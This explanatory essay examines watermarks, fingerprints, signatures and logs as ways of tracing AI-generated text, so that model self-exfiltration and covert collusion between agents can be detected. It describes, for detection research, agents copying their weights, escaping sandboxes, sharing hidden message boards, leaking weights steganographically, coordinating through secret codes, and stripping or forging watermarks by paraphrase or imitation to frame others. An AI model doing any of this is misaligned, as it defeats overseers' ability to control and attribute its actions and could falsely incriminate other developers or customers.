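# Provenance of AI-generated text as a means of detecting self-exfiltration and covert collusion

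## What provenance, self-exfiltration and covert collusion mean

The provenance of a text is evidence of where it came from. For AI-generated text, this evidence may show that a machine wrote it, which model wrote it, which running copy of the model wrote it, or whom that copy was working for. Teachers want such evidence to spot chatbot-written essays, and online platforms want it to label synthetic posts.

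AI safety researchers have a different use for provenance in mind, which is to detect misconduct by AI systems that now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two kinds of misconduct are hard to see from outside. In self-exfiltration, a model copies itself without permission to machines that its developer does not control. In covert collusion, several AI systems coordinate and hide this from their overseers. Someone who could recognise a model's output wherever it appeared might notice an unauthorised copy, or discover that two apparently unrelated accounts belong to the same system. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards written largely for policymakers, lists provenance among the tools for tracing models and their outputs, investigating harm and holding somebody accountable after a model's release.

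### Tokens, weights, sampling and agents

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks one, adds it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model for the next step.

The sampler has much more choice at some steps than at others. Dozens of continuations could plausibly follow "My favourite city is", but only one could plausibly follow "two plus two equals". Entropy measures this choice. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy of the step is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and a single possible token gives 0.

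The probabilities come from the model's weights, which RAND, the American research organisation, defines as all the parameters a model learns in training. RAND points out that an attacker who obtains the weights can exploit the developer's work directly. Weights are numbers in files, so anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the files on their own servers and sell access through an interface (an API) that takes text in and sends text back. In that case the developer also runs the sampler. Much of what follows depends on the distinction between weights and sampler, because a thief can take the weights without the sampler.

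*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents. In practice, an agent is a model plus a harness, an ordinary program that turns the model's text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model. One set of weights can run thousands of agents at once, each with its own instructions and record of what it has done.

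### Four levels of origin

At its coarsest, provenance can establish only whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This helps an investigator who suspects that an online persona, or one side of a correspondence, is an AI, but it doesn't identify which company to contact.

Knowing which model wrote a text narrows the search to its developer or, if the weights are public, to everyone who has downloaded them. Bengio and colleagues think model identity matters especially for open-weight models, because these circulate on sites ranging from mainstream hosts to dark-web forums, and because knowing which model was involved can affect how people respond to a harm.

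Provenance can also be more specific than the model, identifying the running copy or the account that started it. Two agents with identical weights may work for rival firms, so an investigator of collusion wants to know which copy sent which message. Bengio and colleagues describe proposed identifiers that would distinguish separate conversations with the same model.

The last level is the person or organisation responsible. Bengio and colleagues write that after an agent causes harm, investigators need to know which system did it and under whose authority it was acting. An account name may not show who is responsible, because account holders lose their passwords and some resell access. Laundering here means passing text or actions through another model, account or reseller to hide their source.

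Evidence at one level does not supply evidence at another. A developer might be certain that its model wrote a fraudulent email but have no idea which customer asked for it. Conversely, a signed contract ties its text to a company but does not show whether a lawyer or a chatbot drafted it.

None of the levels concerns motive. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, separates the provenance of an agent (its model, its training data, who deployed it) from the provenance of what the agent produces. It notes that evidence about an agent's origin can establish where the agent came from and how it was built, but that no such evidence can establish why the agent acts as it does, or whether its behaviour at a given moment matches what its principal wanted.

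### Four carriers, and who has to cooperate

Evidence of a text's origin may be a watermark, a fingerprint, a signature or a log, and each depends on different people cooperating.

A watermark is a statistical pattern deliberately added to text and detectable by a test with the right key. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A sampler watermark comes from the software that picks the tokens, so it is present only if whoever runs that software chooses to add it. The developer trains a weight watermark into the model's parameters, so it appears wherever the model runs, without any help from the person running it, at least until someone alters the weights.

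A fingerprint is a trait that identifies a model, and it can be natural or planted. An investigator can use a natural fingerprint, such as a habit of phrasing, without the cooperation of whoever produced the text, but needs samples from known models for comparison. In the simplest planted fingerprint that Bengio and colleagues mention, a model is trained to give its name and version when asked who it is. To read that sort of fingerprint, the investigator has to be able to question the suspect system as well as examine its text.

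Signatures and metadata travel alongside the text. The producer attaches a statement of origin and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that neither the statement nor the content has changed. The best-known format is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it, and *AI Identity* gives OpenAI's use of it in generated images as an example. This carrier depends the most on other people's cooperation, because the producer must sign and everyone who passes the file on must leave the signature attached. Copying a paragraph into a new window leaves the signature behind.

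A log is the operator's record of the requests, outputs and actions that pass through the system. It doesn't require marking the text. The operator must keep the log and be willing to give others access to it, and the log covers only what ran on that operator's machines.

Agents complicate this because much of what they do never reaches anyone as prose. *AgentMark* (2026), a proposal for marking agents' behaviour, gives the example of a model that writes a sentence about bookmarking a post under a certain tag. The harness reduces the sentence to two operations, "bookmarking" and "tagging", which removes most of the words that could have held a watermark. *AgentMark* instead puts the mark in the agent's choice among possible actions. Without a mark of this kind, an investigator looking at actions has mainly logs and signatures to work with.

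### Theft, self-exfiltration, escaped agents and slow leaks

People speak of an AI "escaping" in several quite different situations. What matters for provenance is who controls the sampler afterwards.

In the most familiar situation, a person steals the model: an intruder or an employee copies the weight files and runs them elsewhere. The thief then controls how the model runs and, as te Lintelo and colleagues stress, can use a sampler with no watermark in it. A watermark in the weights is copied along with the files. Distillation is closely related to theft. Someone trains a new model on an old one's outputs, which copies much of the old model's behaviour without taking any files.

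In self-exfiltration, the model itself copies its weights. A model on its own cannot read its weights because it only turns text into more text, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains. But an agent with a command line and access to the right file system could copy the weight file like any other file and start a new instance from it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) separates propensity (whether the system tries) from capability (whether it would succeed). It divides capability into hacking a machine and copying the weights, harness and prompt onto it.

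In their tests, which used deliberately vulnerable machines and instructed the models to replicate, several open-weight models did all of this. The best succeeded in a third of the runs where it did not refuse. Models available only through an API could not transfer their own weights, so the experimenters had them install an open-weight model's files instead. Strictly speaking, neither group exfiltrated itself, because the developer of an open-weight model gave up control of the weights by publishing them, and an API model would first have to get into wherever its developer keeps the files. The experiments do show that current systems can carry out the remaining steps, from breaking into a new machine to running a working copy.

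The *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, which collects passages by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gives a rule of thumb for whether a developer controls a model: "is the model running on your servers". If the model is running on someone else's servers, the developer can contact their administrator but may get no reply. Leike thinks exfiltration is probably irreversible, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to find. He also says that a misaligned model might leave against its developer's wishes, or a person inside or outside the company might tell it to leave. The� second possibility makes self-exfiltration harder to distinguish from theft. In both cases, whoever set up the new server controls the sampler, whether that is the model or a human accomplice.

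Developers commonly run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the commands can access. An agent that escapes its sandbox can do damage on other people's systems while its weights stay where they were, so escape is distinct from self-exfiltration. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it could do because it still had them. In a case like this, the developer's own sampler still picks every token.

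The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, though not ones that could withstand serious attempts to stop them. The term can apply to more than one of the cases above because it doesn't specify where the weights are. If rogue agents call the company's usual service, their text still comes from the company's sampler. If they start their own server from the same weights, it no longer does, even if the server is in the company's own data centre.

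Finally, weights can leak slowly inside ordinary outputs. Someone who has tampered with the developer's servers, or conceivably the model itself, hides fragments of the weights in answers that look normal, and an accomplice outside collects the answers and reassembles the file. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each contains 432 billion bits, so leaking it at one hidden bit per token would take 432 billion tokens of output. During the leak, the answers still come from the developer's machines, but the developer may control the sampler in name only, because the choice among plausible tokens is the obvious place to hide the bits.

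| Case | Where the model runs | Who controls the sampler | Carriers that can exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steal the weights | The thief's machines | The thief | Weight watermark, fingerprint |
| The model copies its own weights out | Machines outside the developer's control | The copy, or whoever helps it | Weight watermark, fingerprint |
| An agent leaves its sandbox | The developer's servers | The developer | All, including the sampler watermark and the developer's logs |
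| Weights leak inside outputs | The developer's servers, then wherever someone rebuilds the model | The developer, unless someone has tampered with it; later, whoever rebuilds the model | All during the leak; afterwards weight watermark and fingerprint |

### Three kinds of collusion

Collusion also needs to be divided into types, and *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) does so by where the evidence lies. The study's simulated market can illustrate these types. In it, several AI sellers compete, and each may post short messages that the others read.

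If two sellers explicitly agree on a price in their messages, a monitor that reads those messages might catch the collusion.

The two might instead share a private code. In Denamganaï's example, a message that begins with S means the partner should hold its price, and one that begins with L means it should lower it. Everyone else sees a bland remark about the market. The pair must share something the overseer lacks, such as a key, a convention or an instruction. If they hide it well enough, no monitor that reads only the messages can do better than guess, so Denamganaï looks for evidence in what the partner does after reading the message. The first-letter code depends on wording, but another code might depend on the choice of topic, which would survive rewording.

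The sellers might instead have the same interests. If both earn a bonus on their combined profit, each has a reason to keep prices up, and their messages can stay neutral. Reading the messages or watching for reactions to them then reveals no signal, because the sellers aren't using the messages to coordinate.

Collusion can be covert in the ordinary sense even when people can read the messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in the July incident roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared an unauthorised message board. The agents wrote their messages in the directory names of a software package store, and a person can read much of what they wrote.

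### Aaronson's question and the argument for provenance

In October 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the general question behind all this in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a workshop of the UK's AI Safety Institute. While on leave at OpenAI, Aaronson had devised a watermark for language models that changes how the sampler uses its randomness but leaves the model's probabilities alone. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it worried that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor, but Google DeepMind deployed something very similar.

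Colleagues in AI alignment sometimes tell Aaronson that they care more about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity than about undergraduates cheating on term papers. Aaronson answers that the cheating is one instance of a deeper problem, which is whether, and in what senses, anyone can "stamp" an AI so that its outputs are "always recognizable as coming from that AI". Such a stamp would have to work wherever the model ran and whatever happened to its text. Aaronson concedes that this may look futile, since translation already defeats the watermark from Aaronson's time at OpenAI. For Aaronson, the interesting research problem is to mark text at the level of ideas, so that the mark survives translation and paraphrase, though it is not yet clear even how to state that goal formally.

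The talk stops short of saying how a stamp would help against a dangerous AI. Spelled out, the argument that provenance can expose self-exfiltration or covert collusion needs four premises:

1. **Carried.** The text or action bears some trace of its origin.
2. **Survives.** The trace is still legible after people or other models have edited, paraphrased, translated or passed on the text.
3. **Checked.** Someone with the necessary key, records or access actually runs the test on that text.
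4. **Discriminating.** A positive result is much likelier if there has been misconduct than if there has not.

The first premise depends on who controls the sampler and how much entropy the text has. Aaronson told a reader who raised the point that text cannot carry a watermark where the good answers leave no choice. The second concerns what happens to a text between its author and its reader, whether or not anyone is trying to hide anything. The third is partly institutional. Aaronson complains that Google makes people apply for its detection tool and has granted access sparingly.

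The fourth premise is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the test. A test's false positive rate is the share of texts that a model didn't write, such as human prose, that the test attributes to that model. A test could have a false positive rate of zero and always identify the model that wrote a text, but the text could still come from a paying customer who used the model as its developer intended.

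## How text is watermarked, and how marks are lost or forged

Most text watermarks are sampler watermarks. A few hundred of the sampler's picks can form a clear pattern, though a single pick is no evidence. For text generated on a developer's own servers, the first two premises (that text carries a trace of its origin, and that the trace survives) depend largely on how strong this pattern is and how much rewriting it can withstand.

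### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the scheme against which researchers still compare new ones. At each step, the sampler does the following:

1. It feeds the token just written, together with a secret key, into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green share is $\gamma$, often one half.
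3. It adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token in the usual way.

The lists change with every preceding token, so the scheme doesn't favour any word throughout a text.

Adding $\delta$ to a green token's raw score multiplies its odds against any red token by $e^\delta$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta = 2$. If a green and a red token were equally likely before, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. If the red token had a 99% chance and the green one 1%, the model still picks the red one about 93% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also analysed a "hard" version that forbids red tokens altogether. That version is easier to detect, but it would stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red.

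To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model. A writer who knows nothing of the key should land on green with probability $\gamma$ at each token, so a text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones. If it contains $G$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations.

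With $\gamma = 0.5$, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.24$, a score that an unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at $z = 4$, for a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. Their marked texts of this length contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of them were detected. Most of the misses were texts with little entropy, typically human writing that the model had memorised and repeated almost word for word.

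The false positive rate holds only if each token is an independent draw. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that mentions Barack Obama thirty times would contain thirty green tokens from one chance draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair of tokens only once. An investigator would need this correction even more for server logs and form letters, which are far more repetitive than essays.

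### Changing only the source of randomness

Green lists alter the model's probabilities, which can lower the quality of the text. Aaronson's scheme, devised at OpenAI and usually called the Gumbel scheme, leaves them unchanged. A sampler needs random numbers to choose among tokens, and this scheme takes them from a keyed function instead of an ordinary random number generator. For each candidate token, the function computes a number $r$ between 0 and 1 from the key, the last few tokens and the candidate. Nobody without the key can tell these numbers from random ones. The sampler picks the candidate with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that candidate.

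Suppose the text so far is "My favourite city is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lisbon" 0.3. The keyed function returns $r = 0.5$ for "Paris" and $r = 0.8$ for "Lisbon". Then "Paris" scores $0.5^{1/0.7} \approx 0.37$ and "Lisbon" scores $0.8^{1/0.3} \approx 0.48$, so the sampler picks "Lisbon". The values of $r$ would differ with another key or other preceding words, and overall the sampler would pick "Paris" 70% of the time.

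The proof is short. If $r$ is uniformly random, the chance that $r^{1/p}$ falls below some value $x$ is $x^p$. For a token to win with the value $x$, it must have that value (density $p\,x^{p-1}$) and all the others must fall below it. Since the others' probabilities add up to $1-p$, that happens with probability $x^{1-p}$. The token's overall chance of winning is therefore

$$\int_0^1 p\,x^{p-1}\,x^{1-p}\,dx = p$$

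which is what the model gave it in the first place.

The winning tokens tend to have high values of $r$, so the tester checks for high values. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard score, the sum of $-\ln(1-r)$ over the tokens of the text. In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average. "Lisbon", with $r = 0.8$, contributes 1.61. The total for unmarked text follows a known distribution, so the tester can set the false positive rate exactly.

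A plain Gumbel scheme always produces the same text from the same prompt and key, and if a phrase recurs, the sampler can get stuck in a loop. Meta's *TextSeal* switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), solves the problem with a tournament. In effect, the sampler draws many candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. A keyed function decides which of each pair goes through to the next round, and the sampler outputs the last one left. Like the Gumbel scheme, SynthID-Text changes only the sampling, and detecting the watermark doesn't require the model.

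There is good evidence that such marks don't hurt quality. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's mark as a version of SynthID-Text and reports that Google DeepMind served marked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Sander and colleagues ran 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, and their raters couldn't tell the difference either. The mathematical guarantee, however, applies only to each token taken singly and averaged over keys, and it can fail for a whole response in which the same run of tokens recurs.

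### Text with little choice

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1, "Paris" wins whatever its $r$ is. Its $r$ is then an ordinary random number, and the token adds 1 to the score on average, as in unmarked text. Likewise, with green lists, an almost certain token appears whether it is green or red. Entropy therefore limits how strongly any text can be marked.

For the Gumbel scheme, the limit has a formula. Sander and colleagues show that a marked text of $T$ tokens has an expected score of at least

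$$T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right)H$$

where $H$ is the total entropy of the text in natural units. In bits, this comes to an extra 0.45 or so for each bit. An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the marked text has one bit of entropy per token, its expected score is at least 89 higher, which is more than six standard deviations. At a tenth of a bit per token, the guaranteed surplus shrinks to 9, and chance alone often produces that.

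How freely the model can choose its words affects detection much more than the length of the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a marked passage of only 36 tokens, with $\gamma$ set to 0.25, so about 9 would be green by chance. There were 28, and the odds against that happening by chance are more than ten trillion to one. They also give the opening of an ordinary programming loop as text that nobody could attribute, because a person and a machine would write it the same way. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), which added marks to existing documents by having a model reword them, similarly found that the marks worked well on Wikipedia articles and books but poorly on code. Anthropic gives proofreading as another weak case, because if Claude corrects only the grammar of someone's essay, only the corrections can carry the mark.

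Better tests can help a little. *TextSeal* estimates the entropy at each token and gives more weight to tokens where the sampler had a real choice, so that the forced ones don't dilute the signal. But there may be little left to gain. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) proves that a simple test for the Gumbel scheme is close to the best that any scheme could achieve without access to the model, at least in an idealised setting where the model's probabilities at each step are independent draws from one distribution.

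Operators can also unintentionally remove entropy. Most samplers have a "temperature" setting that controls how often they choose less likely tokens. At zero, the sampler always takes the likeliest token, which leaves no random choice for Aaronson's scheme to use. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes the temperature or two related settings.

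Watermarks are hard to find in agents' working traffic because a file path, a shell command or a reply of "done" leaves almost no choice of wording. An agent's emails, reports and longer messages to other agents are much better places to look.

### A key for each account

A single key can show only that a developer's sampler probably produced the text. If the developer gave each account or each running copy of the model its own key, the same test could identify the account or copy. A tester would check the text against every key to see which one matched. "Multi-bit" schemes can also encode a customer number in the pattern itself.

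Trying many keys makes chance matches more likely. With a million accounts, each with its own key, and a threshold of $z = 4$, a text marked with none of the keys would still match about 30 of them. To keep the chance of any false match at one in a thousand, each key's test needs a false positive rate of one in a billion, or a threshold of about $z = 6$. For a green-list text of 200 tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$, the tester would then need 143 green tokens instead of 129. This is feasible for unedited prose, since the marked texts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues averaged nearly 160. But the higher threshold leaves less margin for editing, so as someone edits a text, the tester will lose the match to the account before the match to the model.

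Account-level marks are mathematically possible, so developers who don't use them have other reasons. Anthropic states that Claude's mark contains nothing that would reveal the user, the organisation or the conversation.

### Can any mark survive a determined attempt to remove it?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark "strong" if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without making the text noticeably worse. The proof does not rule out "weak" watermarks, which only have to resist a specified kind of change, such as a limited number of word swaps.

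The assumptions concern what the attacker can do:

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a candidate text is at least as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- **Varying text.** The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The argument is roughly that a mark with a low false positive rate must be absent from nearly all the good answers to a prompt, because otherwise it would flag innocent people who happened to write one of them. Marked answers are therefore a small fraction of the good ones. An attacker who keeps making random changes to a marked text, and keeps only those that do no harm, eventually gets a text unrelated to the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the scheme, and can use a much weaker model than the one that wrote the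 text. In experiments on three schemes, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average $z$ from between 3.5 and 8.2 to below 1.7, which is too low for the test to tell marked text from unmarked with any confidence. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the altered versions.

The assumption that a capable model can judge quality looks safe for most prose. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing it, so a model that can write a good essay can also grade one, and this gets truer as models improve. The assumption is less safe where quality only becomes clear later, as with a long business plan or a large program that nobody has run yet.

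The assumption about varying text is less secure. It fails when there is only one good answer, but Zhang and colleagues point out that no one can watermark such an answer anyway. It may also fail when there are several good answers but small steps can't easily turn one into another. A mathematical proof, for example, might have two quite different forms with nothing acceptable between them. Nobody has shown that the set of good answers is connected in the required way for real documents, so I wouldn't treat the theorem as covering everything a model can write. The assumption is very plausible for emails, reports and posts.

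The theorem is less sweeping for covert messages because it only requires the attacker to end up with a text of equal quality. For a term paper, any other essay that earns the same grade will do. Two agents that are coordinating need the message to keep its content, which leaves them fewer versions to choose from. Ordinary language still offers many ways to say the same thing, so this constraint slows the attacker down but doesn't guarantee that the watermark survives.

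If an escaped agent rewords its own message, the new version also carries the mark, because every token still comes from the developer's sampler. Anthropic makes the same point about translation, since Claude chooses every word of a translation it produces. To lose the mark, the agent needs another program or model to do the rewriting. This is not hard for an agent with a command line, since the agents in the tests by Air and colleagues could install an open-weight model on a new machine.

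### What rewriting does in practice

The theorem shows that a watermark can be removed, but not how much effort that takes. Recent measurements suggest it takes very little. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) marked texts of about 360 tokens and had a model less than half the size of the original one rephrase them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test missed 70% of texts with a single-key Gumbel mark and 90% of those with a single-key green-list mark. With two keys, which dilute the signal, it missed 82% and 95%. Replacing one word in ten at random was much less effective, with miss rates ranging from under 2% for the single-key Gumbel mark to 34% for the two-key green-list mark.

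Translation makes most schemes' watermarks even harder to detect. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase and translate 200-token watermarked texts. The table gives the share that the test still detected at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, with the share at 5% in brackets.

| Scheme | Untouched | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
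|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% (39.4%) | 2.7% (8.0%) | 1.9% (7.1%) |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% (60.7%) | 2.3% (6.1%) | 2.5% (6.9%) |
| ATW, a semantic mark | 100% | 64.6% (89.0%) | 1.3% (9.1%) | 0.3% (2.1%) |
| Dual-embedding, a semantic mark (stronger setting) | 99.9% | 54.3% (83.1%) | 52.1% (90.4%) | 29.9% (75.4%) |

After translation, the test flags text marked with the green list, SynthID-Text or ATW at close to the rate expected by chance. Both semantic marks survive paraphrase better than the other two schemes because they tie the pattern to meaning. An ordinary scheme computes its pattern from the exact preceding tokens, so changing one of them scrambles the pattern that follows. A semantic scheme computes it from an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Unlike ATW, the dual-embedding scheme also shifts the probabilities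 of related words in similar ways, so a synonym or a translated word keeps some of the signal. That is probably why it is the only one of the four that remains detectable after translation. It is a step towards the watermark on ideas that Aaronson hopes for.

The best numbers have caveats. Schäfer and colleagues set their thresholds on unmarked English text, and they warn that the false positive rate may be different for paraphrases, German or French. The stronger setting also reduces quality somewhat. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, unmarked text won by a net 11 percentage points. A 5% false positive rate means that the test flags one unmarked text in twenty, which is far too many for scanning traffic in bulk.

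*PASA* (2026) describes another semantic mark and reports a more optimistic result. After a small language model had replaced individual words, 97.5% of marked texts were still detected at a 1% false positive rate, and detection of unaltered text was nearly perfect beyond 300 tokens. Word replacement leaves the sentences otherwise intact, so this figure isn't comparable with those for full paraphrase. Marks trained into a model's weights are also vulnerable to paraphrase, which cut detection of te Lintelo and colleagues' weight watermark to 35% on one model and 57% on another.

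An investigator can partly make up for a weakened watermark by testing more text. Suppose a paraphrase leaves 55% of the tokens green where chance predicts 50%. In 200 tokens that gives $z \approx 1.4$, which is too weak to identify a watermark, but in 2,000 tokens it gives $z \approx 4.5$. An investigator with many messages from one suspected source could therefore pool them and find a mark that is undetectable in any single message.

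Mixing has the opposite effect. If the 200-token text with 130 green tokens is placed in a human-written document that totals 2,000 tokens, the surplus of 30 green tokens is spread over the whole document and $z$ drops from 4.24 to about 1.3. *TextSeal* therefore searches for marked stretches within a document, and its test still detected the mark with high confidence when unmarked text had diluted the marked part tenfold.

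### Forged marks

A false positive rate applies to people who write without any knowledge of the mark, so it doesn't cover someone who has studied marked text and is trying to imitate it. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that the usual guarantee against false positives assumes the writer has never seen the model's output. A $z$ of 8 therefore makes a chance match extremely unlikely, but it doesn't measure the probability that someone forged the mark.

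In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent under $50 on queries to a marked model and learned enough about its pattern to both forge and remove the mark, with an average success rate above 80%. They attacked green-list schemes, including one that researchers had thought safe. Their results also suggest that length gives less protection against removal than it had seemed to. A popular paraphrasing tool had almost never removed that scheme's mark from long texts, but knowledge of the pattern raised its success rate to over 80%.

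Later forgery attacks need less data and work on more kinds of scheme. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) exploits the traces of a mark that a model picks up when it is trained on marked text. The attack made one model's text look like another's, and it worked on sampling-based schemes as well as green lists. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 example pairs and forged one scheme's mark in 62% of attempts while keeping the meaning of the text, compared with 6% for an earlier method that used 10,000 examples.

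The defences have improved too. A scheme that computes its pattern from more of the preceding tokens gives a forger more combinations to learn. Milis and colleagues found that a forger working only from samples could fake most texts when the pattern depended on two preceding tokens, but at most 3% when it depended on three. Using more tokens is not enough by itself, because the scheme that Jovanović and colleagues defeated also used three, though it combined them in a simpler way. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) showed that the forgeries of the time left traces that distinguish them from genuine marks. It is less clear whether newer forgeries leave such traces.

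Forgery also affects who can check a text, which is the third premise. Developers keep their tests private partly because a public one might help forgers. In experiments by Milis and colleagues, forgers succeeded about 1% of the time or less when a public test answered only "marked" or "not marked", but up to 79% of the time when it showed a score for every token. They propose publishing one of two keys and keeping the other private, so that a forger who works from the public test produces text in which the two halves of the mark don't match. Most forgeries then fail the developer's private check. A careful forger with access to token scores still passed up to 45% of the time, so only the yes-or-no test seems reasonably safe to release.

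A mark that survives editing can be exploited without forgery. *DualGuard* (2025) describes how someone can add harmful content to a marked text and leave the mark intact, so that the test attributes the altered text to the model. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning but barely changes the count of green tokens. Making marks more robust worsens this problem because the test tolerates larger changes.

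Forged marks could let one AI system frame another. Suppose an agent has been passing instructions to a partner and someone intercepts the messages. If the agent has access to another developer's marked output, it could imitate that developer's mark, and the test would point to the wrong company. If each account has its own key, a forger could also incriminate a particular customer whose number the mark contains, as Jovanović and colleagues warn.

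Lin and colleagues have built a scheme that would prevent this in some cases. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a text passes their test only if it is close to something the marked model wrote. The test can also recover the original passage, so an investigator could see whether the incriminating words were the model's or came later. But "close" here covers only texts in which some symbols have been replaced with others. It doesn't cover paraphrase, or even insertions and deletions in general, so a message that another model has reworded would lose both the mark and this protection.

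## Recognising a model that runs outside its developer's control

Text from an unofficial copy of a model does not carry a sampler watermark, because whoever runs the copy chooses the sampler. This is a serious objection to using provenance to detect self-exfiltration, and it applies to the watermarks that companies have deployed, including Anthropic's mark for Claude.

A weight watermark avoids this problem, since the thief copies it along with the files. But the model has to learn the pattern, which can be difficult. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao et al., 2025) studied models trained to imitate a green-list sampler. When the green list depended on the two preceding tokens, the model hardly learned it. The test scored a marked text above an unmarked one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weight watermarks therefore tend to use simple patterns that depend on one preceding token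 or none.

### Hiding a mark in three experts

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts". Each of their main layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. Watermarking of Experts, which te Lintelo and colleagues published in August 2026, hides a mark in just three of a model's experts.

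The developer starts from a secret seed, which determines where the mark goes and what it looks like:

1. The seed selects a quarter of the vocabulary as green words. This list stays the same throughout every text, whereas the lists in the standard green-list scheme change at each token.
2. The seed also selects three experts, each from a different layer in the second half of the model.
3. The developer retrains those three experts and leaves the rest of the model alone. Wherever the router selects one of them, the training pushes the model towards the probabilities that a green-list sampler would have produced. Everywhere else, it pushes the model towards its original probabilities.

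How reliably the mark can be detected depends heavily on which experts carry it. When te Lintelo and colleagues put the mark in the first half of the model, they detected fewer than 5% of marked texts, probably because the late layers have the most influence on the next word. They also avoid the experts that the router selects least and most often. The rarely used experts process too little text to learn the pattern, and the busiest ones handle text so varied that a small adjustment can't push all of it towards green words.

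The developer can test a suspect text by running it through its own marked copy of the model, without access to the thief's machine. The router's selection at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so the copy reproduces the selections and shows where a secret expert would have been active, at about a third of the tokens. The developer then counts how many of the words chosen at those points are green.

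The count means little without knowing how many green words to expect. For each of these points $t$, the developer asks the unmarked model for $\mu_t$, the total probability it gives to green words. If $H$ is the number of green words actually found, the score is

$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

Suppose a text of 300 tokens has 100 such points, and the unmarked model gives green words a total probability of 0.25 at each. That model would choose 25 green words on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{18.75} \approx 4.33$. If the text has 48 green words at these points, $Z = 23/4.33 \approx 5.3$, which is close to the average for marked texts in the experiments. A green word that the unmarked model would almost certainly have chosen adds almost nothing to the score.

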